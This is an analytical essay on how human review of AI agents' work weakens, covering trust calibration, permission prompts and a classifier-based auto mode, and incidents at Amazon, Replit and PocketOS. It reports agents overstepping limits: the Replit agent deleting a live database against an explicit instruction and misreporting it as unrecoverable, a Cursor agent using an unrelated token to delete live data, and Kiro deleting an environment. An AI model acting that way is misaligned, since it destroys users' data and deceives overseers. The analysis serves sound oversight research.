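A comment may also concern a different part of the change. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) studied 2,870 pull requests that changed a project's instruction files for AI agents. They selected only pull requests with at least one comment from someone other than the author. In 33% of them, reviewers commented on other parts of the pull request but not on the instructions. Altogether, 72% had no substantive review of the instruction file, though a simple count of comments would have classed many of these as reviewed.

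When people did comment on the instruction files, 19% of their comments were bare approvals. AI reviewers more often summarized the change without judging it, in 40% of their comments. These summaries can make a pull request look well reviewed when no person or AI system has assessed it.

Even a detailed comment under a person's name may have been written by an agent. The Bashi AI engineer gave eight approvals in ten minutes, each with a written review of 459 to 870 characters. The length of these reviews doesn't show whether the engineer examined the code carefully beforehand or checked only what a review agent reported.

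Requests for changes show that a reviewer was willing to object, so a reviewer who approves hundreds of changes without requesting a revision deserves a closer look. At Bashi AI, reviewers requested changes on 2.7% of pull requests before the team began working under the approval rule and on 5.2% afterward. But a low rate can also mean that authors fixed problems before submitting, or that reviewers raised them informally.

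Approvals can also hide objections. One Bashi AI engineer approved two pull requests on the condition that someone fix a misleading figure. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals, and both changes merged without the fix.

These signs are more informative together, and when a team compares how the same reviewer handles similar changes over time. If a reviewer approves faster and comments less often while the changes get longer, they are probably reading less. The approval record doesn't show what they checked, so the team can ask them.

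The most convincing sign that a check took place is a finding that required more than reading the change. One Bashi AI engineer reported that a new test failed in three of five runs, although it had passed the automated check. Both engineers said their reviews had mattered most when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data or extreme values. Such a finding doesn't prove that a person did the check, since review agents can run the tests too.

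## Why a good record leads people to check less

An agent's success, like overload, can lead reviewers to approve changes without reading them. When an agent is nearly always right, checking its work rarely turns up a fault, so people put less effort into checking. This is often sensible, but people can easily check less than the agent's record justifies.

### Calibrated trust

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. People overtrust a machine when they trust it more than its abilities justify, and distrust it when they trust it less. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted a faulty navigation system for 24 hours while the ship drifted off course and ran aground. Operators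 at some paper mills made the opposite mistake by rejecting automated controls that could have helped them.

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior, so one can occur without the other. A developer may distrust an agent's code and still approve it because they have no time to read it.

Trust can also be right on average but wrong in particular cases. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for how well a person's trust distinguishes between a system's different functions. A team might trust a coding agent too little with tests and too much with database migrations. If most of the agent's past changes were simple, its good record is weak evidence that it handles migrations well.

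A good record can also mislead because it partly reflects the review. Suppose 0.4% of an agent's changes are faulty and review catches half of the faults. The team then finds faults in about 0.2% of merged changes. If the team mistakes this for the agent's own error rate and drops review, the rate doubles. Over 1,000 changes, that means about four faults instead of two, and the team could easily attribute the difference to chance.

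### Missing failures that rarely happen

Psychologists call poor monitoring of an automated system "automation complacency". Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that complacency occurs when people do several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

An experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) showed this effect in a flight simulator. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to step in whenever it missed a malfunction. They caught about a third of the missed malfunctions when the system's reliability stayed constant and 82% when it alternated between high and low. Participants who only had to monitor the gauges caught nearly all of them. A developer who reviews an agent's steady output between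 other tasks is in a similar position to the constant-reliability group, although the developer has to make a decision on each change.

People are also more likely to miss things that are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled luggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. They gave up searching sooner because they seldom found anything. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found far fewer misses in a similar task when people could correct their last answer, so some of the errors were probably hasty key presses.

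Finding a bug requires more understanding than spotting a hammer, so these percentages may not apply to code. But they suggest that a better agent makes its reviewers worse at catching the faults that remain. The better agent would still be safer overall. With Wolfe's figures, a tenfold drop in faulty items, from 10% to 1%, cuts the share of items that contain a missed fault about fivefold, from 1.6% to 0.3%.

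### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. This is a smaller decision than approving a pull request, but users make it so often that Anthropic has a lot of data on it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. The figure had reached 97% by August 2026, when the company published *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

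Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they were willing to object when asked about the direction of the work.

An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence of inattention. Partway through a coding session, the research company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's "auto mode", in which a classifier checks each action in the user's place, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked only from 937 to 943.

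Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people get worse at catching them as sessions go on. However, testers who click through prompts quickly may be more likely to reach 50, so the drop could partly reflect who was still being tested. The testers also had no codebase of their own to protect, which probably made them less careful than developers at work, although they knew they were being evaluated.

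The classifier did slightly worse in an earlier test on real cases, missing 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted at Anthropic, some of which an employee had stopped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. Users know what they agreed to, so an attentive user has an advantage here that the experiment with planted commands did not measure.

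Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and this share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off altogether.

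More experienced users tend to check the tool's individual actions less. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Some of this difference may arise because people who distrust the tool are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but an interruption isn't always a safety check. In 17% of cases, people interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting also works only if the user notices the problem in time, and a command can delete data in a second, before the user can react.

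### Trust in AI-written code

Reviewers say they are wary of AI-written code. In the survey behind *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 64.9% of respondents initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones. If they ran out of time while still unsure about part of a change, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. When checking difficult logic, 52.6% sometimes relied on a human author's reasoning, while 15.0% relied on AI output because it passed its tests.

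If a good record wore down this caution, the reviewers who had seen the most AI-written changes should have been the least wary. They were slightly less wary, but the correlation was weak (−0.13), and the differences between groups with different amounts of exposure were not statistically significant. Reviewers may still have become less cautious in practice without noticing.

A smaller survey suggests that bad experiences don't reliably make people careful either. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), 99.1% of 116 respondents had accepted AI-generated code that later turned out to have a subtle bug, but only 25.0% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. More experienced respondents tended to read more carefully, so familiarity with programming may lead people to check more, and familiarity with a particular tool to check less.

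Experiments have mostly tested whether people judge code differently when they believe AI was involved. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026), Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues had 447 Microsoft engineers each review the same four pieces of code, and randomly varied whether the author had used AI and whether the author was junior or very senior. Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on the ratings, though some participants may have overlooked the disclosure, which was part of a short message.

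In an experiment, engineers rated identical code as better, more readable and more secure when it carried a senior engineer's title. A title is a rough substitute for a good record, so this suggests that reputation can affect how people judge code they are reviewing. However, the title did not affect how many comments the engineers left, and the experiment did not test whether they found fewer bugs.

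Of these engineers, 97.8% themselves used AI to write code. Butler and colleagues compare their result with a study by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers gave engineers lower competence ratings if they used AI. Almost all of the difference in ratings came from reviewers who had not adopted AI. Using AI may therefore reduce people's distrust of it, but people who already trusted AI may also have adopted it sooner.

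Two other experiments point in different directions:

- Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, asked 385 participants to accept or reject a proposed revision to some code. Whether the label named a human or an AI had no statistically supported effect. Participants accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex.
- Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, had 125 participants, mostly master's students, choose between two security fixes. AI had written both, but the researchers then told participants that a person had written one of them. Some switched to the supposedly human fix, although most ignored the information.

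These experiments show how people react to a label, not whether a good record makes them complacent. None of them gave participants months of good results from an agent and then tested whether the participants missed a fault.

Evidence from real projects is also indirect. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored how closely the new functions in each pull request to the open-source project crewAI matched its existing code. A higher score probably meant more duplication. Agents' pull requests averaged 0.287 and people's averaged 0.153. Across a wider set of 3,858 Python pull requests, reviewers' comments on agents' work were more often neutral or joyful, and less often angry or disgusted, than those on people's work.

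Huang and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant, so they miss the duplication. But they did not check whether reviewers had missed it, and reviewers may have noticed the duplication and seen no point in getting angry at software. Some reviewers do look for what agents lack. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes a study in which most human interventions on agents' pull requests gave guidance, such as explaining the project's conventions.

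### How organizations drift

Organizations can also become less careful after repeated success. The best-known account is sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Hot gas was not supposed to damage the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets, but engineers found damage after the second flight, in 1981. They studied it and judged the risk acceptable. Later flights came back with more damage but landed safely, and each safe landing made the next launch easier to justify. Vaughan called this growing acceptance of damage the normalization of deviance. The people involved had largely followed NASA's procedures, so they did not think they were breaking rules. In January 1986, a seal failed and seven astronauts died.

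Jens Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) describes how managers look for ways to cut costs and workers look for ways to save effort. Both pressures push the work toward the limit of what is safe, and nobody knows exactly where that limit is. Several layers of protection can hide how close the work has come to the limit, because skipping one check usually has no visible effect while the others still work. In software, a reviewer may skim a change because it passed its tests, while its author writes fewer tests because a reviewer will look at it.

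Security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025). Rehberger argues that companies increasingly treat the output of language models as dependable, even though the models do not always follow instructions and attackers can manipulate them. When no attack has succeeded yet, companies mistake this for evidence of security.

Put together, these accounts suggest the following sequence:

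1. An agent performs well, so checks on its work rarely find anything.
2. The checks still cost time, and people or their managers want that time back.
3. People check less carefully, or the organization exempts some of the work.
4. Usually nothing goes wrong, because most of the work is sound and other safeguards catch some of the faults.
5. The organization takes this as proof that less checking is safe, and relaxes the check again.

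The first four steps can be part of a sensible decision. The fifth goes wrong if the organization takes seeing no failures as proof that there were none, without asking whether it would have noticed them.

Companies that measured results before exempting work from review only partly fit this sequence. Vercel chose its stopping conditions in advance, and Assembled compared its own judgments with those of its AI system before relaxing the rules. Both looked for evidence that could have changed their minds, although a short run without reverts is weak evidence about rare faults. Meta judged its looser risk limit by combined averages, which is closer to the fifth step.

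The comparison with Challenger is also limited, because NASA's engineers could see the damage and explained it away, whereas a team with a clean record may have had no warning. Anthropic did have warnings, and it kept a log of cases where Claude had gone too far, such as deleting remote branches after misreading an instruction. It built auto mode partly in response.

Anthropic changed the standard it held auto mode to as the feature spread. When the company first described auto mode, it wrote that switching from careful manual approval was "arguably a regression", and that the feature was mainly for people who would otherwise turn off the checks. By August, the standard was to be at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. Auto mode met that standard, and Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on several plans.

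Comparing auto mode with what users do now is the right way to predict the effect of switching, but almost any replacement will look good if people have already stopped paying attention. The company could also have tested whether people catch more problems when they see fewer prompts. It still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, so it has not treated the average result as proof that auto mode is suitable for everything.

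### When checking less is right

An organization wastes more and more time if it never reduces its checks as an agent improves. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Staff relied on it more as it became more capable, as they should if their trust is calibrated.

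The rule from OpenAI's experiment, that a review is worthwhile only if p × r × C > W, gives a way to estimate how much checking makes sense. Suppose a review costs $25, 0.4% of changes are faulty and review catches half of the faults. The cost of an escaped fault, C, at which review breaks even is then

C = $25 / (0.004 × 0.5) = $12,500

Most bugs cost far less than this. If a typical bug costs $500, each $25 review saves an average of $1. The break-even cost rises to $50,000 if the agent improves until only 0.1% of its changes are faulty, and to $100,000 if reviewers also become less attentive and catch only a quarter of the faults. On these numbers, the team should stop reviewing ordinary changes, unless it values review for other reasons, such as teaching colleagues how the code works.

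A rare, very costly fault can reverse the answer. Suppose one change in 10,000 would also expose customer data and cost the company $5 million. If review catches half of these faults, it saves an additional

0.0001 × 0.5 × $5,000,000 = $250 per change

That is ten times the cost of the review, which would pay for itself even if it caught only 5% of these faults. But the team probably wouldn't know this from experience, because after 1,000 changes there is a 90% chance that it has never had such a fault. From its own record, it would estimate that a review saves $1, when the true figure is $251.

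Adding an automated check can change the answer again. Suppose the check stops 89% of the $5 million faults, as auto mode did with the planted commands, and reviewers catch only 5% of the rest, as the testers did. Human review then saves about $3 per change, less than its $25 cost. If reviewers were more attentive and caught half of what the check missed, they would save $27.50 per change, and review would just pay for itself. Permission prompts differ from code review, so a team would need its own figures, which it could get by planting known faults in a few changes and counting how many its reviewers find.

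## What the incident record shows

The value of review depends on how often severe faults occur and how often a reviewer would catch them. Published incidents are an obvious place to look for both, and by 2026 the press had linked several outages to AI tools. But an agent can cause an outage at a company that has relaxed nothing, and a skipped check can cause one without any AI. Three questions help to tell these cases apart:

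1. Did the organization normally require a human check on this kind of change?
2. Did people waive or skip the check because an AI had done the work?
3. Would the check probably have stopped the harm?

An incident is direct evidence against relaxing review of AI-generated work only if the answer to all three questions is yes. None of the best-known incidents clearly meets that standard, though one at Amazon comes close.

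Giving an agent too many permissions is different from relaxing a review rule, though the two can look alike. Permissions determine what an agent can do by itself, while a review rule determines who must approve a change. An agent with a password for the live system can delete a database without submitting anything for review, even if the company still reviews every pull request. Taking away the password would prevent this, but stricter code review would not.

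### Amazon's Kiro outage

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported on an outage two months earlier at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. It involved Kiro, a coding agent that AWS sells and that Amazon's own engineers use. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the report, which cited four people familiar with the matter. Amazon quickly published a rebuttal. The two sides gave these accounts:

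| | The Financial Times's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | User error: a misconfigured role, which could cause the same problem with any tool or by hand |
| Permissions | AI tools had the same permissions as the engineer using them | The engineer had "broader permissions than expected" |
| Second approval | The engineers did not need one, although Amazon would normally require it | Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access |
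| Size | A 13-hour interruption | A "brief" interruption to one service in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
| Other incidents | An earlier outage involved Amazon Q Developer, another AI coding tool | No second event affected AWS |

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggested. Both imply that the engineer had more access than was safe, and Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand. But this explains only why the deletion was possible. According to the newspaper's sources, Kiro decided to delete the environment, and an engineer working by hand might have chosen a less drastic fix.

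Amazon also said that Kiro requests authorization before acting unless the user configures it otherwise. The engineer may therefore have authorized the deletion, in which case a human check took place and failed, or may have let Kiro act without asking. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve the issue "without intervention", which suggests that Kiro acted without asking.

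The evidence on second approval is also incomplete. The newspaper's sources said Amazon normally required it, yet Amazon made peer review mandatory afterward. Both accounts could be true if Amazon required a colleague's approval for ordinary changes but let engineers with certain roles act directly on live systems. In that case, giving Kiro the engineer's permissions would have let it bypass review as those engineers could, without anyone deciding to exempt the agent.

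The answer to the third question is a tentative yes, because a second person would probably have questioned a plan to delete a live environment if they had read it. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, however, only 13.6% of testers refused a clearly dangerous one. The Stack also pointed out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a "peer" or whether the new rule covers agents' access. If another agent could serve as the peer, the rule would not guarantee a human check.

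In its statements about the other incident, Amazon disputed where it took place but did not deny that it occurred. Amazon told the Financial Times that the incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", then called the claim that it had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the incident had happened elsewhere in Amazon. Too few details have been published to apply the three questions to it.

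### The March 2026 outages

Amazon's shopping site had much larger problems the following month. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop as its retail website*, reports four high-severity incidents in one week. In the longest, on March 5, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their account information for about six hours. At the time, Amazon attributed an outage with these symptoms to "a software code deployment".

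On March 10, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's infrastructure, used a weekly operations meeting to examine what had gone wrong. The Financial Times obtained a briefing note for the meeting. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each fault did widespread damage, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one of several factors.

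According to Roytburg, the note traced this pattern to the third quarter of 2025, and someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting. The Financial Times had seen both versions of the note. Amazon may have wanted to hide an embarrassing cause, or someone may have decided the evidence didn't support the claim. Treadwell also acknowledged, in a note that CNBC obtained, that the company had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI.

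Amazon published another rebuttal, stating that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

The note and the rebuttal could both be accurate. The note covered several months, while the rebuttal covered outages from about one week. "AI-assisted" is also broader than "AI-written", since it includes changes an engineer wrote on an agent's bad advice. We therefore can't tell from the rebuttal how many incidents since the previous summer involved AI.

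Amazon went too far in calling the cause of the wiki incident "unrelated to AI". By its own account, an AI tool gave the advice that led to the mistake. An engineer who read the old wiki page directly might also have been misled, but might instead have noticed that it was out of date. Amazon blamed systems that let one mistake spread too far. That criticism is fair, but the tool still contributed to the mistake.

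The Financial Times also reported that Treadwell's email said junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune that it had no such requirement, and its rebuttal denied more generally that it had introduced "new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools". Amazon also said that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims. The senior sign-off rule should therefore not be treated as an established response to the outages.

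### The 90-day reset

There is better evidence that Amazon tightened review for everyone working on its most important retail systems. Business Insider, citing internal documents, reported that Treadwell had ordered a 90-day "code safety reset". NDTV quotes him announcing "temporary safety practices" that would add "controlled friction" to changes. The reset covered about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which directly affect customers.

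The Mainstream's *Amazon launches 90-day safety reset after major outages hit Tier-1 systems* gives the fullest list of the measures:

- Two reviewers had to approve each code change.
- Engineers had to document production changes and get approval for them in an internal system called Modeled Change Management.
- They also had to use an automated coding system that enforced Amazon's central reliability rules.
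- Directors and vice presidents had to audit how their teams wrote, approved and released code.

The two-reviewer requirement is compatible with Amazon's denial of the senior sign-off rule, because the reviewers did not have to be senior and the requirement applied whether or not AI had helped. Amazon's broader denial is harder to defend, because engineers using AI tools on a Tier-1 system would have faced new approval requirements, just like their colleagues. That denial is accurate only if Amazon meant requirements specific to AI, and someone who read only the rebuttal could easily conclude that Amazon had not tightened approval at all.

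Amazon doesn't appear to have disputed the reset itself. *The Mainstream* reports that a spokesperson clarified only that the updated policy did not require senior sign-off. In a statement to Canadian Occupational Safety for *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, Amazon described the weekly meeting as routine. But all the details of the reset come from Business Insider's reading of internal documents, and other outlets repeated its reporting.

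Business Insider's report also lets us apply the three questions to two of the March outages. On March 2, the site showed customers incorrect delivery times, which reportedly led to 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. The documents listed Amazon Q as a major contributor. This may be the incident with the outdated wiki, although Amazon did not give that incident's date. The reports don't show whether anyone reviewed the change or skipped a required review. A reviewer might have known the guidance was out of date and caught the mistake, but could also have trusted the same page.

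The March 5 outage reportedly cost 6.3 million orders, more than 50 times as many. According to the documents, someone had released a production change without going through the formal documentation and approval process, so the answer to the first question is yes. But the reports don't link that decision to AI, and Amazon's statement allows for at most one AI-related incident that week. As reported, the documents also don't describe the fault well enough to show whether an approver would have found it.

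The most expensive of these outages is therefore evidence about skipping approval, not about trusting AI. The Kiro outage is the most clearly linked to an agent's actions, but it affected only a tool for tracking cloud spending.

*The Mainstream* also reports that some teams had skipped or relaxed two-person review before the reset. If this is right, Amazon was partly restoring an old rule. The claim would be the best evidence of drift in this case, but it is second-hand, and the report doesn't explain when or why those teams stopped following the rule.

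A 90-day reset that began in March would have ended in June. Reports of its launch contain no results, so they can't show whether two reviewers caught more faults than one or whether Amazon kept the requirement. The executives' audits might be the most useful part of the reset, since they could show how often teams had released changes without the required approvals.

Amazon had also been encouraging engineers to use AI. Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* reports a target for 80% of developers to use it for coding at least once a week. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) contains an October memo to engineers in which Amazon's engineering leaders called measures such as AI usage and the number of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed". They warned that turning these measures into targets could make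 software more complicated and expensive, but wrote that the measures correlated well with the results they wanted and would probably continue to do so for some time. The memo doesn't connect such targets to any outage.

### Replit and PocketOS

Two smaller incidents became widely known because customers described them in public. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with an agent from Replit. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. The agent then wrongly reported that the data was unrecoverable, but Lemkin restored it.

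Lemkin had required a human check and would have refused to let the agent delete the database, so the answers to the first and third questions are yes. He had not relaxed the rule, but the agent could ignore it because the rule existed only as an instruction in the conversation. In response, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the service would separate development databases from live ones and offer a mode in which the agent could only plan. Separating the databases limits the damage from a mistake even when nobody is watching the agent.

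PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, lost its live database in April 2026. According to its founder, Jer Crane, a Cursor coding agent running a Claude model was working in a test environment when it had a problem with its credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, in nine seconds. The volume contained the live data, and Railway kept its backups in the same place. Railway later recovered the data.

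PocketOS had created the token for managing web addresses, but the token also allowed its holder to delete data. Railway's interface carried out the command without asking for confirmation. As with Replit, the agent had written instructions not to take destructive actions, but nothing enforced them. There is no sign that PocketOS had required a second person to approve such deletions and then waived that rule for the agent.

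A confirmation step might have saved PocketOS's data if it had clearly warned that the volume was live. Narrower permissions would have been more dependable, since they would have worked even if the person confirming was careless. Both incidents strongly support limiting what agents can access. Neither agent caused the damage by getting a bad pull request approved, so the incidents provide little evidence about code review.

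### When a person did check

Human approval doesn't reliably prevent incidents. In Vercel's experiment with exempting low-risk changes from review, the only incident that led to a rollback came from a change that a person had reviewed and approved. At Anthropic, however, a human reviewer stopped a fix that one agent had asked another to submit.

These two cases can't show how well review works, and incident reports would mislead even if companies published all of them. The reports would include outages caused by dangerous changes that reviewers approved, along with the approvals, but would leave out most of the changes that reviewers stopped, because those usually cause no incident. To learn what review prevents, companies would have to record the serious faults that reviewers find before release.

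The record is also biased in the other direction. A reviewer might not have prevented an outage caused by an unreviewed change, as the CrowdStrike outage shows, but it is easy to assume otherwise in hindsight. Answering the third question requires a judgment about something that did not happen, so hindsight can easily distort the answer.

### Why published incidents are so hard to interpret

Companies rarely publish enough detail to answer the three questions. Amazon wrote an internal postmortem of the Kiro outage, but the public learned of it through anonymous employees and Amazon's rebuttal. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, writes that AWS normally describes outages in short status updates and, for serious ones, a technical summary. Quinn could not recall AWS ever publishing a blog post to correct the Financial Times about a routine outage, but Amazon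 published two in three weeks when the stories involved AI.

Amazon sells the tools involved, so it has a commercial reason to blame configuration or its engineers. Its account could still be true, and the misconfigured role seems to have been real. The critics have their own interests too. Quinn works for a company that helps customers cut their AWS bills, and some Amazon employees doubted that AI tools were useful for most of their work. Lemkin and Crane were customers describing failures of products they had chosen, so both had reason to emphasize the vendor's mistakes.

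The number of articles about an incident can also make the evidence look stronger than it is when many of them repeat one anonymous account. Nearly everything written about the Kiro outage is based on the Financial Times and Amazon's replies. Coverage of the March outages adds CNBC and Business Insider, but they also relied on internal Amazon documents.

Incident databases gather cases in one place, but some repeat mistakes from early news coverage. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarize and classify news reports. Its entry on the March outages, *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), states as fact that "inadequate review of AI-generated code led to service disruptions" and that AWS was affected. Amazon denies that AI-generated code or AWS was involved, and the reporting on internal documents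 doesn't establish that either was.

*Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), the OECD monitor's entry on Kiro, calls the agent's changes "unauthorized". That is doubtful, because the engineer's role permitted them and the engineer may have approved them. The entry also treats the outage of a cost-tracking tool as harm to critical infrastructure. The monitor labels the text as AI-generated and not representative of the OECD's official views, but a researcher who only counted entries would miss these problems. The entries classify incidents by industry and type of harm, but not by whether the organization required or skipped a human check.

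AI involvement is often hard to identify even inside a company. An engineer may ask an agent for advice and then write the change by hand, leaving no sign of AI in the code. A few mistakes of this kind can reverse a comparison. Suppose a company merges 100,000 changes, of which 60,000 involve AI, and has 30 incidents, 20 of them from AI-assisted changes. The incident rates are

AI-assisted: 20 / 60,000 = 1 in 3,000

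Other: 10 / 40,000 = 1 in 4,000

Suppose 20 of 60,000 AI-assisted changes cause incidents, compared with 10 of 40,000 other changes, so AI-assisted changes cause incidents a third more often. If investigators overlook AI's role in five of the 20 incidents and count them with the others, the recorded rates become 15 in 60,000 (1 in 4,000) for AI-assisted changes and 15 in 40,000 (about 1 in 2,700) for the rest. AI-assisted changes then appear to cause incidents a third less often.

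The example also shows why a list of AI-related outages is hard to interpret without knowing how many changes involved AI. AI was involved in two-thirds of the incidents, which looks alarming on its own, but it was also involved in 60% of the changes. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To support that, it would need to publish AI's share of both incidents and changes, and explain how its investigators identify AI involvement.

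Even accurate rates for AI-assisted changes would not show whether relaxed review causes harm, because they don't separate reviewed changes from unreviewed ones. To find out, a company would have to compare AI-written changes that a person reviewed with similar changes that nobody reviewed. Meta and Vercel have published comparisons closer to this, but they are limited by selection bias and small numbers.

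With records from many companies, researchers don't learn only about spectacular failures. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports, but the firms they studied had generally put more time into review. A study by He and colleagues followed a company where human review did decline, but the researchers had no incident records.

Some harm may also not have happened yet. Faults like CrowdStrike's can go unnoticed for months, and much of the unreviewed AI-written code described in company reports is recent. A company can trace a later incident to a relaxed check only if it recorded who or what wrote the change, who approved it and whether a person examined it.

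## Relaxed sign-off outside software

Doctors, officials, consultants and lawyers also sign off on work before it takes effect, and AI now produces some of that work. The best-documented cases include both changes to the rules and failures to follow them:

| Work | Sign-off normally required from | What changed | Who decided | Announced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription renewals in Utah | A licensed practitioner | AI may take over in stages | State officials | Yes, shortly after launch |
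| US transportation regulations | Department staff, then the White House | AI drafts and staff edit, to a much shorter deadline | Department leaders | Only to staff |
| New features at Meta | Human risk assessors | AI decides most cases | Management | Only to staff |
| A Deloitte report for the Australian government | Deloitte | No rule changed | Nobody | – |
| A Sullivan & Cromwell court filing | The firm's lawyers | No rule changed | Nobody | – |

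### Prescription renewals in Utah

In October 2025, Utah agreed to let Doctronic, a health technology company, use AI to renew prescriptions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily set aside a state rule to test a product, if the agency that regulates the field agrees. In this case, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing.

A patient proves their identity and photographs the label on their medication. Doctronic's system checks that the prescription is current and asks about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health. It then either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It can't issue new prescriptions, change doses or renew controlled substances.

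The signed contract, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), reduces physician review in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews every renewal afterward.
3. From then on, physicians review 5 to 10% of renewals each month.

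The state has since made the first threshold stricter. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications must now reach 250 prescriptions before it can move to the second phase, and the state must approve the move. In January, Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) had already described a threshold for each drug class, although the signed contract did not include one.

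The new threshold is much safer. Under the old one, advance review for blood thinners could have ended after 250 patients renewed common blood-pressure tablets, even if physicians had checked hardly any of those renewals. But 250 renewals is still a small sample for detecting rare harm. By the rule of three, a group with no harmful errors in 250 renewals could still have a harmful error rate as high as 1.2%.

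### What Utah's physicians found

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate.

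The method behind the 97% figure favors the AI. A second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had not accepted the AI's recommendation, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A second physician might have rejected some of the renewals that the first accepted. However, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, so some of the disagreement may reflect ordinary differences of opinion. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, and the state has started an independent evaluation.

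When Doctronic's AI declined to renew a prescription, physicians agreed 69% of the time and called the other decisions overly cautious. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. That might help patients, but the system would also approve more borderline cases, and agreement rates from before the change would be weaker evidence about the new version.

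About three months after launch, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated the risk in cases of disagreement as "minor-to-moderate" at most. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone might exploit by deliberately misusing the system. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet because it planned to measure most of them in later phases.

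### The dispute over the Utah pilot

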